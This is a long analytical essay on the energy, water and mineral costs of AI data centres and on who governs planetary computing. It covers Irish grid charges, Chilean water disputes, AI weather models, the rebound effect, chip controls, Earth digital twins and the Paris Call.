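Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. In spring 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it had raised this projection to roughly 1,000 TWh, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), and it attributed about three quarters of the rise to AI facilities.

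A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power that data centres draw:

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 gigawatts (GW)

1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 114 GW

A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, so the increase equals the output of nearly 60 reactors running continuously. The growth rate is (1,000 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1, or just under 16 per cent a year, which is slightly slower than the 17 per cent of 2025 but faster than the 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024.

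Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports that they used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the total, which implies world demand of about 27,700 TWh. World demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025, so the share that year was about 1.7 per cent. The IEA expects it to reach around 3 per cent by 2030.

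The figure for 2030 depends on what governments do. In the IEA's latest outlook, the Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). Developers' plans are a much worse guide. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is more than the country's peak demand, and nearly as much as all the world's data centres together drew on average in 2025. Most of the proposed centres will surely never be built at their planned size.

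Data centres' carbon dioxide emissions should grow more slowly than their electricity use. Kitson (2026) reports the IEA's estimate in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Electricity use would roughly double over the same period, so each unit would produce about a sixth less carbon dioxide than now. The energy mix varies widely by region. By 2030 the agency expects gas to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for large American data centres, coal nearly half for AI centres in China, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union. Some American developers, tired of waiting for a grid connection, plan to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that they would need generating capacity 30 to 70 per cent above their demand to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load.

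The spring projection has data centres' emissions doubling to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. This implies that they now emit around 175 million tonnes, less than half a per cent of the carbon dioxide from all fossil fuels. Data centres are therefore not the first place to cut emissions to slow climate change quickly, though few other industries plan to double their electricity use in five years.

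### Water and minerals

Estimates of AI's water use vary about tenfold, partly because some count withdrawal and others count consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a data centre or power station takes in, including what it later returns. Consumption is the part that it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. Lehuedé cites a 2023 estimate by Pengfei Li and colleagues that AI worldwide could account for withdrawals of 4.1 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027, half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws. The same researchers expected well under a billion cubic metres to evaporate. In 2025 the IEA put the consumption of all data centres at about 0.56 billion cubic metres a year, much of it at the power stations that supply them, and expected it to roughly double by 2030. People withdraw about 4,000 billion cubic metres of fresh water a year, mainly for farming.

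In 2019, during a drought, residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago in Chile, heard that Google planned to build a data centre there. They formed a group called MOSACAT. Its members, most of them women without technical training, read the company's environmental report and found that Google planned to use 169 litres of water a second. Running all day at that rate, the centre would use 14.6 million litres, enough for about 86,000 people using 170 litres each, which is roughly the population of Cerrillos.

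In 2024 a Chilean environmental court told Google to take climate change into account, and the company said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Air cooling saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, so part of the burden moves to where the electricity is generated.

The IEA estimated in 2025 that by 2030 data centres would need copper equal to about 2 per cent of current world use, and gallium, a metal used in efficient power electronics, equal to more than 10 per cent. China refines nearly all the world's gallium. Although data centres need more copper by weight, gallium is more likely to run short.

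Lithium extraction is harder to attribute to AI. Lehuedé also interviewed members of a council of eighteen Lickan Antay communities, who oppose lithium extraction in the Atacama Desert because of the water it takes. Lehuedé acknowledges that neither they nor MOSACAT talked much about "AI". The desert's lithium goes mainly into cars, though the link with AI is getting stronger. The IEA expects data centres to hold 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half within a second.

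### Who pays in Ireland

Data centres use 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity, but they cluster together, so their share in one place can reach a quarter. They used 25.6 per cent of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*, compared with 3 per cent of Germany's in 2022. Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported in July 2026 that data centres had used 23 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2015. That was more than all the homes in Irish towns and cities, which used 18 per cent.

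Irish electricity consumption grew by 8,386 gigawatt-hours over that decade, and data centres accounted for 77 per cent of the increase (6,423 gigawatt-hours). All other customers together used 8 per cent more than in 2015.

The strain is clearest at Castlebaggot in west Dublin, one of seven large stations that feed the city's local network. Data centres had taken up all its capacity "before it was completed", according to documents from the grid operator Eirgrid described in RTÉ's *Government warned of rising household bills as data centres strain grid* (2025). The government also bought emergency generating capacity outside the normal market, and a confidential memo acknowledged that taxpayers and bill payers would pay for it. A senior official publicly asked, "Is it housing or is it AI?" The prime minister rejected the choice as untrue, and the company that connects homes said a lack of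 capacity was not holding up new housing in South Dublin. Housebuilders, however, reported significant delays in getting connected.

Irish people disagree about how much households have paid for data centres. RTÉ reported that the regulator's latest price review would raise household network charges by 8 to 21 per cent over five years and cut those of large users by 14 per cent. An opinion column in The Irish Times (2026) described an older policy that added €50 million a year to household bills for twelve years to lower large users' bills. That total of €600 million, divided among roughly two million homes, is closer to €300 each than the €600 the column gave. Factories also shared the benefit with data centres, which were still fairly small users for much of that time. The regulator's chair, Fergal Mulligan, says data centres pay their fair share of network charges and denies that households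 bear a "disproportionate brunt" (Irish Examiner, *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*).

Data centres need not raise electricity bills where power stations stand idle, because a large, steady customer helps to pay for them. The IEA compares this to an airline that can lower fares because its planes are full. Dublin's grid had no such spare capacity. The regulator, the CRU, now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their maximum demand. Within six years, they must also meet at least 80 per cent of their annual demand from additional Irish renewables. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, estimates that in recent years new renewables paid for by the industry have covered less than a fifth of its growth.

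Ireland also gains as a leading exporter of computing services. But the firms that sell those services and their customers abroad are mostly not the ones waiting for an electricity connection in west Dublin.

### Weather, forests and power lines

Weather forecasting is probably the clearest case of AI giving something back. In a conventional forecast, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics for each cell, a few minutes of weather at a time. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from about four decades of weather data. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and forty rounds produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It beat the best conventional model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In September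 2023 it predicted nine days ahead that Hurricane Lee would reach Nova Scotia, about three days before conventional forecasts settled on that location.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional model, began issuing forecasts from its own AI system in February 2025. The centre reports that the AI system performs up to 20 per cent better on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

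Those comparisons slightly overstate AI's advantage. The European AI system used a coarser grid than the conventional system, and the energy figure leaves out training. AI weather models are also trained on reanalyses, which scientists make with physical models, and most still need a conventional system to work out today's weather from observations. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the physical model still did better than AI on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, when people most need accurate forecasts.

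The benefit comes from the warnings that forecasts provide rather than the energy saved, which is also tiny compared with the industry's total. If a forecasting centre's supercomputer drew 10 megawatts all year, it would use 0.02 per cent of the energy that data centres use.

Earth observation also brings similarly large benefits for very little electricity. In 2013 the geographer Matthew Hansen and colleagues used Google Earth Engine to examine 654,178 satellite images and found that the world had lost 2.3 million square kilometres of forest since 2000 and gained 0.8 million. The work took a million processor-hours. At perhaps 10 watts per processor, that is 10 megawatt-hours, about what two or three Irish homes use in a year.

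The benefit of such maps depends on how people use them. Brazil began using satellite alerts to direct its forest inspectors in 2004, and by 2012 annual clearing in the Amazon had fallen from about 27,800 square kilometres to 4,600. New reserves and limits on farm credit also helped. Although the satellites still worked as well as before, clearing had risen to 13,000 square kilometres by 2021, under a government that had weakened enforcement.

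Grid operators can use AI to send more power through existing lines. A line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so operators have traditionally set its limit by assuming a hot day without wind. With sensors and local forecasts, they can raise the limit when wind is cooling the line. The IEA estimated in 2025 that such methods could free up to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide. That is more than the 114 GW data centres may draw in 2030, but spare capacity in one country can't relieve a full substation in another.

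The agency's largest estimate is that well-documented uses of AI throughout the economy could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy that final users consume. That is equivalent to 3,600 TWh, more than three times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But these savings depend on overcoming obstacles, while the data centres are already being built. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes this gap in its title. Energy companies told the IEA that their main obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Access to data is another obstacle, because AI can optimise little without it and open-data policies cover only a tenth of the world's electricity consumption.

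### The rebound effect

Efficiency doesn't always reduce consumption. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total use of coal had then risen tenfold because many more people bought iron once it was cheaper. Economists call the part of an expected saving that is lost to increased use the rebound. They call it backfire when the rebound is over 100 per cent, meaning that total use ends up higher than before.

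Weather forecasting shows a mild rebound. Forecasters run many slightly different forecasts to see how uncertain the future is, and the European centre has usually run about 50. In 2024 a team led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used AI to run 7,424, roughly 150 times as many. If each used a thousandth of the usual energy, all 7,424 would use 15 per cent as much as the 50 did, so most of the saving would remain. The larger set also gives researchers a much better view of rare heatwaves.

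AI services as a whole look more like Scottish iron. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. A simple model shows how strongly people would have to respond to lower prices to produce that rise. Suppose the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it uses, e, and the number of tasks people want is proportional to e^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly they respond to price. Total energy is the number of tasks times e, so it is proportional to e^(1−ε). Greater efficiency therefore reduces the total if ε is below 1 and raises it if ε is above 1. A tenfold fall in e and a 50 per cent rise in the total give an ε of about 1.18, which is not an extreme value.

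Rebound is only part of the explanation, although the model makes it look like all of it. Companies have to pay for chips as well as electricity, they are spending ahead of demand, and some of the electricity goes into training. People are also using AI for different tasks, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. People probably don't need to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, because even if every ordinary internet search became a simple AI text query, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres use.

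Rebound could also offset the energy that AI saves elsewhere in the economy. The IEA calculates that faster growth due to AI might raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. AI might save 3 per cent, so the two could roughly cancel out. The agency adds that energy policy will matter much more than either effect.

### What planetary computation is for

Bratton objects to how planetary-scale computation is used. In a podcast interview excerpted in HOLO's *Benjamin Bratton on the Misuse of Planetary-Scale Computation*, he says people could use it for astronomy, earth science and climate research, and calls its use to predict consumer behaviour "one of the world-historical misuses of a technology". Elsewhere he blames a rush to build and to make money by the most convenient means, such as advertising. He concludes that the existing system isn't one with which "complex planetary civilizations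 can thrive".

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about three quarters of its revenue from advertising in 2024, and Meta earned nearly all of its revenue that way. The evidence on how much electricity advertising uses is much poorer. In 2018 Matti Pärssinen and colleagues estimated that online advertising had used between 20 and 283 TWh in 2016, including networks and people's own devices. The range is so wide mostly because companies don't publish what their machines are used for. We also can't tell from the label "AI data centre" whether a building is used for advertising, because advertising systems use AI as well.

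"Misuse" is a strong word if the Stack is an accidental megastructure, because particular companies, not a collective "we", chose to use it for advertising. Crawford would want those companies named. The charge is also too broad. A supermarket that predicts how much bread people will buy tomorrow is modelling consumer behaviour, and it throws away less bread as a result. Bratton seems to object specifically to prediction that companies use to hold people's attention against their interests, and his argument would be stronger if he said so.

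His argument has become stronger in one respect, because research groups now bid for processors against companies with far more money. When processors were plentiful, a company could run an advertising system without taking any away from climate science. Today chips, memory and grid connections are all scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of fast memory to last at least until the end of 2027.

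### One account or several

A defender of the industry might reply that Google's advertising revenue helped to pay for Earth Engine and the chips that run GraphCast, so perhaps the costs and benefits should be counted together. This is partly right, because some costs are shared, including those of cables, chip factories and years of research on processors. Nobody can say exactly how much of the cost of an undersea cable should be assigned to climate science.

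But running costs are easier to separate. Imagine a company that uses 99 units of electricity for advertising and one for a climate model that is worth 200 units to the public. The company could halve its advertising system, save nearly 50 units and keep the whole climate model, so the model doesn't justify that electricity, even though the combined benefits are twice the costs. A benefit can justify a cost only if avoiding the cost would mean losing the benefit. By that test, GraphCast's forecast of Hurricane Lee justifies very little of the electricity used for advertising. GraphCast's final training took 32 chips about four weeks. At some 200 watts each, they used around 4 megawatt-hours, about as much electricity as an Irish home uses in a year. The training data came from a publicly funded reanalysis, so governments could presumably have paid for the chips as well.

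Even a benefit that passes this test may go to the wrong people. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a policy is an improvement if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. John Rawls later objected that utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, ignores the distinction between persons. A family in Cerrillos gets nothing back from a good hurricane forecast in Nova Scotia. Compensation is fairly simple in Ireland, where a regulator can move charges from households to data centres, so those who gain there ought to actually compensate those who lose.

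Money may not settle the dispute in Chile. The activists Lehuedé met were defending water both as a resource and as part of their way of life, and a popular slogan at a march in Santiago in March 2022 was "this isn't a drought, this is a robbery". Lehuedé proposes an "elemental ethics" that starts from such attachments, as a complement to counting litres and tonnes. Running a water system on this ethics alone would be hard, since farmers and hospitals have attachments to water too. But it explains why people can find an offer of compensation insulting.

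A climate model and an advertising system should therefore be assessed separately when the question is whether each is worth what it takes from the Earth, but together when the question is how much a place or the atmosphere can bear. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whatever the computer was doing, so a limit on emissions has to cover both, as does a limit on how much water a data centre may pump from an aquifer in a drought. Once a limit applies, somebody has to decide which uses come first. The Irish rules cover where a data centre connects and how it gets its power, but not what it computes.

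## Who governs a planetary computing system

Ireland's electricity regulator can refuse to connect a data centre in Dublin, but the company can build it in another country and serve the same customers. No public body has authority over the whole system. Bratton thinks this is changing sovereignty, which usually means that each government has the final say within its own borders.

### Platforms that do the work of states

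Bratton argues that as software and hardware take over the functions of states, governing moves into technical systems "at the expense of legal and legislative institutions". Maps are a good example. In 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied a strip of land that Costa Rica regarded as its own, and their commander cited Google Maps, which showed it in Nicaragua. Google admitted that its line was wrong by up to 2.7 kilometres and redrew it. The company had taken over publishing the map that people consult, but it couldn't change the border. The International Court of Justice settled the dispute in Costa Rica's favour in 2015.

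In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a currency for its more than two billion users. Central banks and finance ministers objected, and the project's backers sold its remaining assets in 2022 without having issued any coins.

Bratton also thinks that states are coming to work like platforms, and India has probably gone furthest. Its government has given a twelve-digit identity number, Aadhaar, to more than 1.3 billion people, and banks and phone companies can check their customers against it online. A body set up by India's central bank and commercial banks runs UPI, a system for moving money instantly between accounts. By late 2025, UPI was handling about 20 billion payments a month, more than four fifths of them through two apps, PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay. Indian institutions therefore set the rules for payments that people mostly make through apps owned by American companies.

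A platform can do a state's work without having final authority over it. Platforms can also extend a state's power beyond its borders. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but that autumn the court decided to replace the company's office software.

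Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, find that public authority is moving into private systems through ordinary government contracts. Their main example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Its contract with England's health service started at £330 million and could reportedly reach £500 million. It also has a $30 million contract to build a system for US immigration enforcement. Gane and Burrows argue that democratic oversight comes only after the supplier has become hard to replace. They connect this with a libertarian programme popular among some technology investors, though they don't claim that the ideas caused the contracts. The same sequence could occur without such a programme, because a hospital that has moved its records and retrained its staff will find it expensive to leave any supplier.

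### Hemispherical stacks

Bratton's hemispherical stacks are the rival computing systems of states and blocs, each with its own clouds, apps and rules, and ideally its own chips. He writes that the splitting of geopolitics and the splitting of computing "are the same thing", because building a Stack means building a society. If he means this literally, blocs could never separate politically while still sharing their computing.

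Chip controls seem at first to support him. In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington restricted those too. But the controls then became something to bargain over. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from sales of one chip in China, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful one in return for 25 per cent. Chinese officials, meanwhile, were discouraging companies from buying American chips. An earlier American plan would have sorted all countries into three tiers of access, with Poland and Portugal in a lower tier than France and Germany, although all four belong to NATO. The Trump administration dropped the plan before it took effect.

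Chinese open-weight models fit the claim less well. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China. In October 2025 the head of Airbnb said that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. Chinese and American companies were using each other's technology during some of the worst years of relations between their governments.

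China and the United States still compete over open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked China's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them in early December 2026. That same week, Amazon released Ergo, a downloadable model it presented as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But a company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it even if the two governments stop talking to each other.

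Europe is the hardest case for Bratton. The European Union has its own laws on data and AI, yet three American companies supply about 70 per cent of its cloud computing. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The €500 billion would go towards closing a gap between the political bloc and its computing, so the two are not the same thing.

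Computing has become one of the main things states compete over and one of the main ways they put pressure on one another. This explains the chip controls and Europe's plans, and it is consistent with Airbnb's use of a Chinese model in customer service.

### How a digital twin of the Earth works

Governments compete over computers and also use them to simulate the future and decide what to do now. The most ambitious tool for this is a digital twin of the Earth. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that people keep updating with data and use to guide action. For example, engineers use digital twins of jet engines to predict from sensor readings when a part will wear out.

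The European Union began its version, Destination Earth, in 2022 and wants a digital replica of the planet by 2030. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds the digital twins, while two other European agencies provide the data store and the public platform. The programme's third phase runs until June 2028, according to ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* (2026). There are two digital twins so far. The extreme weather twin forecasts two to five days ahead, using grid cells 1 to 4 kilometres wide globally and as small as 500 metres for particular regions (Hadade, 2026).

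The other twin, described in *The Destination Earth digital twin for climate change adaptation* (Doblas-Reyes, Kontkanen and colleagues, 2026), simulates decades of climate. Three separate climate models divide the planet into cells 5 to 10 kilometres wide and use physics to calculate how air, water, ice and land change in each. The researchers first simulate 1990 to 2014 and compare the results with observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites. They then continue the simulation to 2040, assuming emissions stay high. At the finest resolution, the supercomputer simulates about half a year of climate per day, so the 26 years from 2015 to 2040 take more than seven weeks.

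Other programs read the results as they appear and turn them into estimates of wind power, river flow, heavy rain and wildfire. At the speed the team is aiming for, each model would produce more than 35 terabytes a day. The team has copied everything into longer-term storage so far, but is now discussing what to leave out. That decision will partly determine which questions anyone can later ask of the data.

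The climate twin can also replay a real event in a different climate. The researchers steer the model's large-scale winds towards the winds that blew during the event, and let everything else respond to a cooler or warmer world. For Hurricane Helene, which struck the United States in September 2024, the model produced 247 millimetres of rain in the worst-hit area in the climate of the 1950s, 264 in today's and 271 in a world 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. So warming since the 1950s added about 7 per cent to the rainfall. Because the method fixes the winds in advance, it can't show whether a warmer world would have more hurricanes like Helene.

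The word "twin" fits only part of this. The replays follow the real weather almost up to the present, but nobody can yet correct a simulation of 2040 with observations.

Earth-2, which NVIDIA's product page calls a "planetary digital twin", is a family of AI weather models that, like GraphCast, learn from data. In January 2026 the company released one model that forecasts more than 70 variables up to 15 days ahead and another that predicts local storms up to six hours ahead (NVIDIA, 2026). The storm model learned from satellite images of the mainland United States, so other regions would need their own trained versions. NVIDIA also announced a model that estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations in seconds. Most AI forecasts still depend on conventional weather centres for this step.

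Nvidia promises customers "sovereign" predictions that they "fully own and control". A national weather service can download these models, change them and run them without asking anyone. But it will probably run them on Nvidia's chips, and the United States decides who may buy the best of those.

### Whether a simulation can be sovereign

In *After Alignment*, his lecture for Antikythera, Bratton says that climate politics is at heart an attempt to move government's attention "from the mediation of voice to the mediation of ecologies", and to make scientific simulations "sovereign actors". By "voice" he seems to mean elections, parliaments and other ways people say what they want. He grants that the climate movement doesn't describe itself like this. He doesn't say outright that he approves, though the Long Now Foundation (2025) presents him as wanting a "more intentional, thoughtful mode"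 of planetary computation and governance.

Germany's Constitutional Court came fairly close to what he describes. In 2021 it struck down part of a climate law for leaving too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. The judges reasoned from a climate-model-based estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. But their authority came from the constitution, and they told parliament to write the new targets itself.

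The Colorado River is a closer case. Every August the US Bureau of Reclamation uses a computer model to forecast the level of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, on 1 January. If the forecast is below 1,075 feet, water deliveries are cut automatically. In August 2021 the forecast was about 1,066 feet. The next year Arizona lost 18 per cent of its share of the river, Nevada 7 per cent and Mexico 5 per cent, and farmers in central Arizona lost the most. Bratton calls a simulation recursive when it feeds back into what it models, as this one did by triggering cuts that changed the lake's level.

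The American states negotiated the threshold for the cuts in 2007, Mexico accepted its part under later agreements, and the rules expire at the end of 2026. Although nobody voted on the cuts that August, governments had decided in advance to let the model trigger them for a limited time. This is an ordinary case of delegation. A simulation would be sovereign only if the people who had given it authority couldn't take it back.

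### Halpern on government by constant testing

Orit Halpern, a historian of science at the Technical University of Dresden, fears in *A Government of Agents* (September 2026) that people are drifting towards something like that. She groups Destination Earth and Earth-2 with Palantir's military software and Alibaba's City Brain, which manages cities. She argues that they share a way of thinking about power, which she calls agentic governance. Its supporters imagine handing human decisions to automated systems because they assume that the planet's systems are "permanently in crisis and too complex for human cognition alone".

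Halpern's objection to permanent crisis goes back to 2017, when she, Mitchell and Geoghegan discussed Songdo, a new South Korean city full of sensors, in *The Smartness Mandate*. Engineers there admitted that the system didn't work, but said they could fix the problems in the next city. If every version is a demonstration of a later one, nobody ever has to judge the finished product. The three also complained that the word "crisis" hides differences. A mortgage collapse and an earthquake have different causes and hurt different people, yet advocates of smart systems prescribe more sensors and optimisation for both. In *Rethinking Smartness*, Halpern and Mitchell (2023) add that some of these advocates hope technology could replace politics and achieve "what democracy only promises".

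Governments usually take emergency powers for a limited time and have to justify renewing them. A permanent emergency is a practical worry because powers given to a machine to deal with it would have no natural end date. But climate change will last for centuries, whether or not anyone profits from saying so.

Halpern's main argument is about accountability. After the Second World War, many people came to accept Karl Popper's view that a claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Experimenters say beforehand what should happen, so the result can prove them wrong. Halpern asks how the public can hold scientists or governments to account "when inquiry no longer begins with an explicit hypothesis". She quotes Palantir's promise to use "outcomes as data for continuous improvement". In such a system, a bad outcome only becomes data for the next adjustment, so voters can't point to it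 as evidence that a policy has failed.

She developed the point in talks during 2026. In the summary for one of them, the University of Oslo's *Planetary Experiments*, she argues that platforms reverse the normal order, so that people use a technology first and debate it later, if at all. She also thinks that models that explain causes are giving way to models that only generate likely results, which changes who counts as an expert. In her view, all this experimenting produces separate pools of data for competing blocs rather than one world government. An earlier summary, TU Dresden's *The Planetary Test-bed* (2026), says that constant experiment is also becoming a business in its own right.

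The criticism fits some of her examples better than others. Destination Earth's climate twin does model causes, and the three versions of Hurricane Helene answer an explicit question about causes. Earth-2 has no theory of storms, but when it predicts rain in a certain place tomorrow, anyone there can check the prediction. Her argument is much stronger against systems that act on the people they measure and then evaluate their own success.

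Constant testing can be accountable too. In March 2020, during a real crisis, British doctors began the RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19. They added and dropped drugs as the results came in, but for each drug they said beforehand that they would compare deaths within 28 days. By June they had shown that hydroxychloroquine didn't help and that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They were accountable because they had written down what would count as failure before they saw the results.

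### The Earth as a laboratory

Patients in the RECOVERY trial had agreed to take part. In *The Second Creation and the Destruction of Worlds*, the sociologist Noortje Marres (2026) asks why technology companies assume that they may experiment on everyone else. She lists start-ups that want to light the Earth at night with orbiting mirrors, or to spread particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight back into space. She admits that most of these projects exist only in brochures and on websites.

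Marres thinks this attitude comes only partly from investors rewarding big promises and governments being slow to regulate. To explain the rest, she turns to Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher who wrote about technology after the atomic bomb. Blumenberg traced the ambition to remake nature back through Francis Bacon's idea of experimental science to medieval theology. Some theologians had stressed that an all-powerful God could have made a quite different world. This made the existing world look like one possibility among many, so people could begin to think of making others. Marres concludes that it is too simple to set godless technology against Christian civilisation, as she thinks Pope Leo XIV did in his 2026 encyclical on AI.

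This history doesn't show that the start-ups are wrong, because a belief can have a theological origin and still be true. The comparison with a laboratory is a stronger argument against them. A chemist can repeat an experiment, keep an untreated sample for comparison and throw away the results, but nobody can do any of this with the atmosphere. A digital twin partly solves this problem, since researchers can ruin a simulated planet as often as they like. It could also make a company more confident about experimenting on the real atmosphere.

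### Planetary institutions and many technologies

Blake and Gilman want to change the institutions. They argue that citizenship stops at national borders and covers only people alive now, while carbon dioxide will affect people who aren't born yet. They also want other species to have some political representation, although a river or a forest can't take on duties in return.

*Children of a Modest Star* proposes assigning each task to the smallest institution that can handle it. Most tasks would stay with towns and regions, and national governments would keep those they do well, such as redistributing income. Only a few would move up to new planetary bodies, including one for the atmosphere and one for pandemics. Each body would have authority only over its own problem, so this wouldn't be a world government in the usual sense.

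Deciding who can "handle" a task is difficult. The European Union has had a similar rule since the 1990s, and national parliaments can object when they think the EU has taken on something their countries could do themselves. In the first decade of that procedure, enough parliaments objected together to trigger a review only three times. A government that pollutes also has an obvious reason to claim that it is handling the matter well.

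Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, thinks better institutions would still leave everyone with the same kind of technology. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that each culture's tools grew out of its own view of the cosmos and of how people ought to live in it, a connection he calls "cosmotechnics". On this view, technology isn't one universal thing that some cultures developed faster than others. Colonial expansion and modernisation put nearly everyone on a single path. Hui wants there to be many paths again, with cultures using older traditions of thought to develop new tools rather than going back to old ones.

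By his standard, hemispherical stacks offer very little diversity. The Chinese and American systems train similar models on similar chips for similar purposes, and each government mainly wants to do it faster than the other.

### A dry year on a shared river

Suppose a river runs through two countries. In a dry year, farmers in the upper country take 4 cubic kilometres of water for irrigation. In the lower country, the river's flow keeps seawater out of a delta where two million people get their drinking water. Researchers run a digital twin of the basin 100 times for the coming summer, with slightly different weather each time. Salt reaches the water supply in 60 of the runs. If the farmers take only 3 cubic kilometres, salt reaches the supply in 10 runs, so the model recommends that cut.

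The technology for this largely exists. Destination Earth's river program estimates flow around the world for areas as small as 80 square kilometres. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues consider this fairer, because countries that can't afford to simulate their own climate get the same detail as rich ones. Global coverage also means that a team in Finland could recommend the cut before either government had asked. So far, the programs have been shaped mostly by a small group of selected users, such as a company that advises wind farms.

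If the simulation's result were binding, the farmers would now lose a quarter of their water. That cut depends on judgements that can't be derived from physics, namely that a 60 per cent risk is too high, that a 10 per cent risk is acceptable, and that drinking water matters more than a harvest. Somebody also had to choose the options. The lower country could perhaps move its water intake further upstream, but this would never appear in the model's results if nobody had entered it.

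Halpern's worry applies to what happens after the cut. Suppose the researchers expected one more cubic kilometre of water to cross the border, but only 0.7 arrived because some irrigation water had always seeped back into the river and the cut reduced that seepage. A system that adjusts itself would lower its estimate of how much water a cut sends across the border, then recommend a bigger cut the next year. If the researchers had published their forecast, the farmers could point to the missing 0.3 cubic kilometres and ask for an explanation before giving up any more water.

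Marres's laboratory comparison helps to decide which farms should lose water first. A farmer can leave a wheat field empty for one summer and plant it the next, but a dead orchard takes many years to replace, even if the model turns out to have been wrong. A cautious basin authority would therefore cut water to wheat fields before orchards.

Under Blake and Gilman's rule, a body covering the whole basin should make the decision, since each country alone would favour its own people and a planetary body would be needlessly large. Local irrigation districts could still choose which fields to leave dry. Mali, Mauritania and Senegal set up a basin organisation for the Senegal River in 1972, and they jointly own a dam at Manantali that supplies electricity to all three. Without a shared benefit like this, an upstream country has little reason to join an organisation that can only take water away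 from it, so in the imaginary basin the lower country would probably have to pay the farmers.

Bali offers the kind of evidence Hui needs. Farmers there have long coordinated planting and irrigation through a network of water temples. In the 1970s the government urged them to plant fast-growing rice as often as they could, and many stopped following the temples' calendar. Pests multiplied and water ran short. In 1993 Stephen Lansing and James Kremer published a computer model of 172 farmers' associations along two Balinese rivers. Pests starve when neighbouring fields lie empty together, but farmers who all plant at once also need water at the same time. In the model, harvests were best when the associations coordinated in groups of about the size the temples already covered.

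An upper country with a tradition like this might find a better way to save water than cutting every farm's supply equally, and outsiders building a basin model could easily miss it. But the temples and the fields were both in Bali. Hui's argument is less useful when two countries have different traditions and each claims the water under its own. They would need a shared measurement of the river and a rule both had accepted, preferably before the drought, as on the Colorado.

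### The Paris Call

Governments have agreed on much less about AI than about the Colorado River. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would alert one another to serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

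The list of signatories to the Paris Call supports Bratton in one way, since companies signed beside governments and outnumbered them. Two of the leading American developers signed even though their government did not. But the Call is far from the kind of institution Blake and Gilman have in mind. On the Colorado, anyone can check whether the forecast is below 1,075 feet and whether the cuts followed. The Call sets no deadline or limit, so it is hard to say when a signatory has broken its word.

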